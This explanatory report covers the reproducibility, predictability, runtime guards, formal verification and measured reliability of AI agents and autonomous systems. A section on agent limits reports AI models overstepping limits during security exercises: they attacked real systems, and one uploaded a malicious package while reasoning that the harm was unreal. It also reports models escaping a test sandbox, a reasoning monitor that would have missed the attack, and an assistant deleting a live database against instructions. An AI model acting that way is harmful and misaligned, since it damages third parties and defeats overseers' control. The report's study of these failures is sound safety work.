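An agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls tools such as a database or a search engine, reads the results and decides what to do next. Random variation in a chatbot's wording may be trivial, but in an agent it can change which action is taken. Hydari and Iqbal imagine an agent handling a customer's refund request. In their invented figures, the model gives a 64% probability to looking up the order, 20% to passing the case to a person, 14% to asking a question and 2% to refusing. One random draw decides which of these happens, and the agent's later steps depend on the result.

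The tutorial sorts the differences between runs into six layers.

| Layer | What can differ between runs | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The random draws | A seed, with the same model, context and settings |
| Running the model | Batch size, rounding, model version | Batch-invariant software and fixed versions |
| Context | Documents found, stored memories, the list of tools | A saved copy of everything the model was given |
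| Control program | Retries, timeouts, rejected outputs | The same program, rules and timing |
| Tools and the outside world | Database entries, web pages, the clock, people's replies | Recorded tool results, or a frozen copy of the data |
| Outcome for the business | Whether the customer gets her money | No direct control; the firm has to trace and measure it |

A seed affects only the choice of tokens. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot control how the provider runs the model, and Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers who offer a seed setting promise only their best effort. Unlike the other items on the list, the outcome for the business only reflects differences that started elsewhere.

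Some of these differences are desirable. If the agent looks up an order on Monday and finds it in transit, then finds it delivered on Wednesday, its two replies should differ, because repeating Monday's reply would make the agent perfectly repeatable but wrong.

To replay what an agent did, a firm therefore needs a log of the context, the settings, the model version and every tool result, as well as the seed. Even a full log contains only the results the agent requested in the original run. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent a mistake and reruns the case, the agent may ask for a different customer's record. That record won't be in the log, so the engineer will also need a working copy of the database. How consistent today's agents are from run to run has to be measured, as discussed later under reliability.

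### What reproducibility is good for

If a server's load can change a model's answer, an engineer who edits a line in a prompt and gets a different answer can't tell from one run whether the edit caused it. She would have to run both versions many times and compare the averages. With a fixed seed and batch-invariant software, running each version once is enough to tell for that input. The same setup lets investigators reproduce a failure after an accident and then change one thing at a time.

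Reproducibility also lets outsiders check claims. Suppose a hospital pays for a particular model and suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. The hospital or an inspector could check by running the same request on a matching system and comparing the outputs bit by bit. If outputs weren't reproducible, the provider could attribute any mismatch to ordinary variation.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes extending this kind of check to training. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, so the only way to audit a model is to repeat the declared procedure and see whether it produces the same model. Besides a seed, the auditor needs the training code, data and settings, the random numbers in the order the program drew them, the exact software and the same kind of chip. Hatta cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven trained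 networks, one of them commercial, but the cost of a second training run is a serious obstacle for the largest language models.

Repeatable arithmetic can make a model better, but only through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program rewards the good ones, and a trainer adjusts the weights using the probability of each token the model wrote. If the trainer rounds differently from the server that ran the model, they compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Xin and colleagues used a training recipe known to collapse. With ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, and the model's success rate on a mathematics competition dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. When the trainer and the server used identical arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. The improvement comes from the new weights, so running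 an already trained model deterministically doesn't make it better.

### Repeated mistakes

A system can be repeatable and still useless. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that returns the same meaningless token to every request, which would meet their definition of determinism perfectly. In the maths test described above, a real model in deterministic mode still got about 6% of the problems wrong. In the terms used earlier, determinism removes some of the variation that comes from r and s, but it can leave p unchanged.

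*Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, a Substack essay, responds to readers who hoped that Thinking Machines Lab had solved AI's unpredictability. The essay accepts the lab's findings but says that people are complaining about other problems, such as invented citations and refusals that a user can get around by rephrasing the request. These problems come from how the model was trained, and they remain even when the arithmetic is perfectly stable.

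Determinism also doesn't make a system's response to new inputs predictable. An engineer who has tried a question on a deterministic system knows how it will answer that exact question, just as the clerk in the warehouse knew the labels for her catalogue photographs. But the engineer knows much less about how it will answer if one word changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed at substantial rates on paraphrased or reordered versions.

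The essay also argues that determinism can do harm, because an error that never changes is harder to spot and looks authoritative. This claim is convincing, though no measurements support it. A customer who asks the chatbot twice and reads "Monday" and then "Tuesday" knows not to wait at home based on either answer. If it repeats "Tuesday", asking again doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right.

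The essay's other concern is that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules, is easier to exploit if it works every time than if it works only occasionally. This concern is less clear-cut. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds one time in ten on a system that samples its answers. An attacker who can retry freely has a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts, so the randomness offers little protection. On a deterministic system, a prompt that fails once will keep failing, so the attacker has to find new wording. Repeatability helps attackers most when they get only one attempt at the real target but can practise beforehand on an identical copy.

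### When randomness is harmless or useful

Randomness is harmless when every likely output is acceptable. Nobody is worse off for reading "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York". It can also be useful. A firm that wants ten ideas for a slogan needs different outputs, and a model that always picks the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. Voting among several sampled answers also helps only if the answers can differ.

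Joshi and colleagues make the strongest case for randomness, claiming in their subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". They argue that reducing a language model's probabilities to a single answer throws away information about the model's uncertainty and hides its rare failures. Suppose a chatbot running at a temperature of 1 gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt once in 200 times. A single test at temperature zero will probably miss this failure, but if 10,000 users send that prompt every day, the firm should expect about 50 dangerous replies daily.

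But this objection applies to greedy decoding and to judging a model by one answer per question, not to determinism itself. With batch-invariant software and SGLang's per-request seeds, a tester can keep the temperature at 1 and run the same prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000 to get 1,000 different samples. If sample 437 is dangerous, she can reproduce it exactly and send it to the engineers.

Some methods need randomness to provide a guarantee. An attacker can often make a neural network mislabel a picture, for example by reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, with changes too slight for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing protects against this. It makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, uses the network to label them all, and returns the most common label.

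In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how much protection this gives. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to at least a fraction p_A of all possible noisy copies, where p_A is more than a half, then no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64.

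The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the winning label must keep its majority. The proof does not depend on how the network works inside, so the guarantee holds even for a completely opaque one.

This guarantee has limits. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.64 spread evenly over every value is less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The system also has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can choose in advance. And the certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, even if the label is wrong.

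A fixed seed could even do harm here, because an attacker who knew exactly which noise the system would add could look for a picture that fools the network on the resulting noisy copies. The Miller–Rabin test has the same weakness if someone replaces its random picks with a fixed list. Designers can still save the seed after each run so that investigators can replay the run, as long as outsiders can't learn the next seed.

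## Unpredictability and what bounds on behaviour achieve

A fixed seed makes a system repeat itself, but an engineer may still not know what it will do with an input she hasn't tried. There are four main reasons for this, and bounds on behaviour can help with all of them.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Some systems, from the logistic map to a network with billions of weights, take too much computation to predict. An engineer with a copy of the network and the exact input can run the copy to learn the output in advance, but she usually has no quicker method. A pedestrian stepping in front of a self-driving car can't do this, because he has neither a copy of the car's network nor the time to run it.

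Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that nobody can show a superintelligent system to be safe, since such a system could run any program at all. They relied on results such as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that the same reasoning would make every program unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

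Other systems are unpredictable because a tiny change to the input can produce a large change in the output. Attackers exploit this with adversarial examples, such as the subtly altered pictures that randomised smoothing protects against. Many slight changes can add up to a large one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a node adds them all up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by one step on the 256-step brightness scale, and lowers all the others by one step. Each change moves the sum by only 0.00004, but they all move it in the same direction, so it rises by about 5.9. Raising and lowering the numbers at random would have moved the sum by only about 0.015, because the changes would mostly have cancelled out.

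Bloomfield and Rushby describe attacks that are easier to carry out. Researchers have made patterns that cause a given network to mislabel almost any picture they cover, and small stickers that make it misread a real traffic sign.

A third source is input unlike the training data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that correctly identified 96% of German traffic signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The foreign tests included only types of sign that also exist in Germany. Someone who had seen only the German results would have overestimated the network's accuracy in China, and its own confidence might not have shown the drop in accuracy. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that a network's estimates of its uncertainty get worse on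 unfamiliar data, where people most need them.

Finally, a system may be a better planner than the person watching it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But they could predict that it would beat nearly everyone. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. He tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

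Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue in a position with twenty legal moves. She has no idea which it will play, so she gives each a 5% chance. In another game she has the same position against a program that picks its moves at random. Her forecast of the next move is the same in both games, but she expects to lose the first and win the second. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it is probably a good one for a reason she missed, whereas a strange move from the random program is probably a blunder.

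An observer who knows what a skilled planner is aiming for can often predict the result without predicting the steps. That is reassuring only if the steps are acceptable too. A warehouse manager whose planning software maximises parcels per hour can be sure that parcels will move quickly, but she may not foresee that robots will queue in front of the fire exit. She needs a rule that keeps the exit clear whatever the plan is.

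### How a guard works

A guard enforces such a rule while the system runs, an approach engineers call runtime verification. *GURU* traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In that design, an unverified but high-performing component controls the system most of the time. When the system nears the edge of its safe range, a decision module hands control to a simpler component that engineers have verified.

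In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft, which counts as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace called a geofence. The engineers begin by stating this safety property, which they define by the aircraft's position, without reference to the AI system.

They then choose a fallback, an action that keeps the property true if everything else goes wrong. Here the fallback could be a hard turn away from the fence. An aircraft flying at speed v and banked at 45 degrees turns in a circle of radius v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second the radius is about 1,020 metres, so an aircraft heading straight for the fence needs that much room to turn parallel to it. If it takes two seconds to start the turn, it needs another 200 metres.

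Several times a second, the guard calculates where the aircraft would be at the next check if it followed the AI system's proposed command. If there would still be enough room to turn away, the guard lets the command through. If not, it discards the command and starts the turn.

Let S be the set of all positions, headings and speeds from which the fallback would keep the aircraft inside the fence. The aircraft starts in S, and the guard allows a command only if it leads to another state in S. Otherwise the guard orders the fallback, which keeps the aircraft inside by the definition of S. The aircraft therefore never crosses the fence. Nobody has to predict or explain the function f, because the argument covers every possible output y, including surprising commands that come from a hard calculation, an adversarial input, unfamiliar weather or a brilliant plan.

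The argument depends on the guard having accurate measurements of position and speed, a correct formula for the turn, and controls that respond correctly to its commands. But engineers have long experience of checking these things, and none of them involves machine learning.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a geofence guard on an F-16 fighter. The pilot flew straight at the fence. As the jet got closer, the software gradually took more control, until it had banked the jet parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence with aggressive commands, but the jet stayed on its heading. The guard would have treated the same commands from a neural network in the same way.

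### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the guard uses no AI or machine learning, so engineers can justify strong confidence in it by conventional methods. The geofenced aircraft is in this class because its guard gets the aircraft's position from an ordinary navigation system. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually to detect what is around it.

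The difference matters because most autonomous machines have two parts. The perception part turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby cars and people with their positions and speeds. The action part uses that picture to decide what to do. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging these parts and their guards. Four of them show the main choices.

| Arrangement | Where the guard gets its picture of the world | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
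|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | No |
| Backup guard | Its own conventional sensors and software | Yes, if it covers the hazards and people can accept its interventions |
| Action guard | The AI system's own picture | No, because an error in the picture misleads both |
| Action guard and backup guard | One from the AI system's picture, the other from its own | Yes, because of the backup, which has to act less often |

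The more elaborate designs add diverse perception systems, a form of redundancy discussed later.

Sometimes a designer can change the task so that a conventional guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of letting it share a road with cars and pedestrians. Many factory robots can similarly work inside a virtual cage. A car on an ordinary street cannot be isolated in this way. It is easy to state the rule "do not drive into people" and to check a planned path against a list of people, but on a busy street, machine learning may be the only method that can produce that list well enough.

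### What the Uber car recorded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the software's records that the car's radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) had both detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

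| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
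| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

An action guard that relied on the same interpretation of the scene would have been useless for most of those five seconds, even if its check had been perfect. It would have compared the car's planned path with an object that appeared stationary, or seemed to be travelling along another lane, and approved the plan while the woman was still in danger.

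The software did recognise an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent the car from braking violently for hazards that didn't exist. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. When it ended, the car could not avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

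The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of this. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the software's limit, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. If the brakes had reached that limit at once, the car would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39.

The car also had a backup, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

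That left the human operator as the last safeguard. She looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it, while her phone was streaming a television show.

### False alarms and narrower operating conditions

False alarms are a real problem, but Uber's one-second delay was a bad way to deal with them. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every three hours, and the car behind may hit it. Designers are then tempted to make the guard less sensitive or turn it off.

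A better answer is to make the guard's interventions rare. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard can't identify boxes, so it treats the box as an obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer that also treats the box as an unknown obstruction, but looks further ahead, could have changed lanes in good time. Nuclear power stations are similar in that one system runs the plant, another brings it back if it strays from its normal range, and a third shuts it down only when both have failed. The shutdown system provides the guarantee, but emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so operators value the layer that makes them rare.

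A guard also enforces only the property that someone has specified. Emergency braking protects against hitting something in front, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews, which even a perfect collision guard would not prevent.

Engineers can reduce what a guard has to handle by narrowing the operating conditions. A guard restricts what the output y can do, while operating conditions restrict the inputs i and the surroundings s. Narrowing the conditions helps most with unfamiliar inputs. A delivery robot that works only inside one hospital will never meet a snowplough, so nobody has to predict how the robot would respond to one.

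Uber's software had operating conditions too. Operators could turn on self-driving only on mapped routes, a limit the software enforced. The company also limited tests to 45 miles per hour and ruled out heavy rain and snow, but operators had to comply with conditions such as the weather themselves. The conditions didn't exclude people crossing in the middle of the block. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people, so the software's designers had assumed a quieter street than the one it drove on.

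Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and giving a car several backup guards, each suited to one situation. They call these situations micro-ODDs, after "operational design domain", the engineers' term for operating conditions. In slow traffic, forward radar and emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, a guard that uses cameras to look further ahead and reduces speed earlier would be gentler. Each guard would give fewer false alarms than a single guard for every kind of road. The car would also need a detector that reliably recognises which situation it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning, but this isn't certain.

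### Proofs about neural networks

Unlike a guard, which checks one action at a time, formal verification aims to prove beforehand that a network's outputs will stay within certain limits for every input in a given range. The example node from the beginning shows the basic method. It received inputs of 6 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and passed on 1. If sensor errors could put the first input anywhere from 5.9 to 6.1 and the second anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, the lowest possible sum is 0.5 × 5.9 − 2.1 = 0.85, and the highest is 0.5 × 6.1 − 1.9 = 1.15. These two calculations cover every combination of inputs in those ranges, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

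A verification program repeats this through every layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two nodes both pass on the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third node subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0. A program that stores only the ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two numbers are equal. It can recover some precision by splitting the problem into cases, such as treating a node's positive and zero outputs separately. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 nodes can produce more than a billion.

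This works for small networks, with clever ways to avoid checking most of the cases. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance between aircraft. Each has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore state their requirements exactly. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

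VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, compares verification programs on ACAS Xu and about thirty other benchmarks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is much worse than none. In 2026, a program that its developers had built in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, came second. So the tools are getting easier to build, but larger networks are still hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers, a modern type of image network, therefore have only two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly in a test with ten categories.

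The competition also includes VGGNet-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it concern robustness, meaning whether the label stays the same when the picture changes slightly, in this case through changes to the brightness of anywhere from one pixel to all of them. As with randomised smoothing, a proof of robustness doesn't help if the original label was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that even robustness proofs have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and that accuracy is what matters anyway.

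Faster computers won't remove this second difficulty. Nobody can write a formula that picks out, from all possible lists of pixel values, the ones that show a pedestrian. If somebody could, there would be little need to train a network. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are five meaningful numbers supplied by other equipment, and the proofs assume that those numbers are right.

One workaround replaces the camera with a network that generates pictures. In a VNN-COMP benchmark from Stony Brook University, this generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four other numbers that vary the scene, and draws what the camera might see. Verification programs then try to prove that a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true figure. The input is again five numbers, but a proof covers only pictures the generator can draw.

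Even a correct proof may describe a slightly idealised network, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline cases can therefore change from pass to fail depending on how the network is run, for the same reason that a chatbot's answer can change with batch size.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

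The most ambitious proposal for mathematical bounds is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, and they compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to under 0.4%.

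The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and others can check the certificate. The certificate might be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

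The geofence argument is a small example of this method. Its world model is the formula for an aircraft's turn, its specification is the fence, and its proof is the few sentences about S. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the method to specifications such as "take no action that causes a person harm", which would require someone to define harm and causation and to model much of human life.

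Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that they only move the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. A member of the original team defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and names Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's critiques as the two most substantive.

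Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They ask for cautious world models, which allow for more than will really happen. A model in which any pedestrian may suddenly sprint in any direction would cover the woman in Tempe, however the software labelled her, provided it detected her. But a car proved safe in that model could barely move along a busy street. A less cautious model would let it drive normally, but somebody would then have to show that real pedestrians behave as the model assumes. Hatfield-Dodds seems right that the proof can't settle whether they do. Writing the assumptions down still has some value, because an outsider can then dispute a particular one.

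Progress since 2024 has mostly been in areas where the world model is simple. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November, ARIA (2025) announced that it had cancelled the selection of a team for one of the programme's main strands. It also widened another, which had concentrated on controlling physical systems, into a general set of mathematical tools for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA based its new plan on the observation that AI agents can write software far faster than people can verify it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. A chip or a program comes with an exact description of what it should do at each step, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection has much less force there than on a street.

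### Limits on what an agent can do

For agents built on language models, the most practical bounds are limits on permissions and spending. Suppose the firm with the refund agent sets its payment system to reject any refund that is above £50 or would take the day's total above £1,000. The firm also lets the agent read customers' orders but not change them. Nobody can predict which refunds the agent will grant, or what a dishonest customer might talk it into, but the firm can't lose more than £1,000 a day in refunds. A cap on the agent's calls to the model would similarly limit the bill if it got stuck in a loop.

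These limits work because the payment system enforces them and the agent cannot change them. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than £50", is only part of the input i. It may make large refunds rarer, but the model can still produce one. Spending limits also restrict only spending, so they would not stop an agent from refusing every honest customer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows what can happen when a boundary exists only in the prompt. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each exercise required the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude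 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

The statement in the prompt did not close the connection, and it may have made matters worse. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. Another model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so stopping may have been luck.

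Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. Its new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Prompts must also give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, which would make the claim false.

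Anthropic also added guards that use machine learning. A classifier now blocks attempts to escape from a test environment before the action runs, and the company found that its live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal. The action guard in a self-driving car has the same weakness, because it gets its information about its surroundings from the system it is supposed to check.

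Real isolation can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An enforced boundary therefore has its own probability of failure, and a developer who relies on the boundary needs evidence of how low that probability is.

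## Measuring unreliability, and where testing runs out

To estimate a failure probability, we have to count both the failures and the occasions on which the system could have failed. News stories usually report only the failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The incident proves that the assistant's failure probability isn't zero, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many sessions ended harmlessly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore uses such stories only to classify the causes of failure. It gives a rate only when someone has recorded the exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or tools called.

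Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For a system that handles separate requests, this depends on p, the failure probability defined earlier, which is a weighted average over the kinds of request the system receives:

p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ

Here q₁ is the share of real requests that are of the first kind, p₁ is the chance that the system fails on a request of that kind, and so on for all m kinds. If failures are independent, the chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time then has a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a failure.

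### What an average hides

Suppose two refund agents each fail on 5% of requests. The first has a 5% chance of failing on any request. The second handles every English request correctly but fails on every Welsh one, and Welsh requests make up 5% of its traffic. The firm can fix the second agent's problem by sending Welsh requests to staff, but it has no similar way to pick out the requests the first agent will fail on. Until the firm makes that change, though, the second agent will fail the same customers every time, even if they ask again.

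An average also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed at 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misfiles a document, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

To measure what the average doesn't show, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They gave each model tools so that it could work as an agent, and used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or pay refunds. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up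 in the correct state.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from effects such as rounding and batching, described earlier. The agents also attempted five reworded versions of each task, with the abbreviations and small mistakes people make when they type. In some other runs, a program disrupted about a fifth of the agents' calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. In others, it changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A separate language model searched the transcripts for broken rules.

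The team's measure of consistency starts from the variance of a result that is either a success or a failure. If an agent fails a task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is a half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score for the task:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

The paper writes the formula with the success rate instead of the failure rate, but the result is the same because squaring removes the sign.

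| Failure rate on the task | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 − 1)² | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1 − 1)² | 0 |
| 0.9 | (1.8 − 1)² | 0.64 |
| 1 | (2 − 1)² | 1 |

An agent that always fails is therefore as consistent as one that always succeeds. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes the experiment's scores, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

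Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04, four to one scores 0.36, and five identical results score 1, so this agent would average 0.2. The formula in the paper's first version had a worse error, which gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Four readers independently reported it, and the team corrected it in the final version.

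### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years the models span. The team's overall reliability score rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The score's components changed in different ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Repeated runs of the same task | Little |
| Calibration | The agent's average confidence and its success rate | Clear improvement |
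| Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Resistance to faults and new formats | Accuracy with and without the disturbance | Already close to the maximum for most models |
| Resistance to rewording | Accuracy on original and reworded tasks | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Safety | Rules broken, and how seriously | Far fewer violations, though some severe ones remain |

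Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs differ more. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

The paper uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent's confidence matches its success. This has two separate parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate between its successes and its failures. Unpredictability, as defined at the beginning of this report, is about forecasts, but the agents in this experiment rated their confidence only after they had finished. Accurate ratings would still help a user decide which results to check.

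"Reliability" also has an unusual meaning in the paper. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and resistance to disturbances, and deliberately leaves out accuracy. Suppose an agent always solves the same 10 tasks out of 100 in the same way, always fails the other 90 in the same way, and correctly predicts, with full confidence, which ones it will solve. If rewording and faults don't change its results, it gets a perfect score of 1, even though its 90% failure probability makes it very unreliable by this report's definition.

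New agents fail less often than old ones on these tasks, which is compatible with the paper's main finding, but their remaining failures are still hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

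They describe their score as a working measure, because the engineers' definition of reliability needs three things that AI agents lack: an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions. This fairly describes a general assistant that may meet any website or instruction, but it applies less to the refund agent, whose owner has a refund policy and years of customers' messages.

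### Results from newer models

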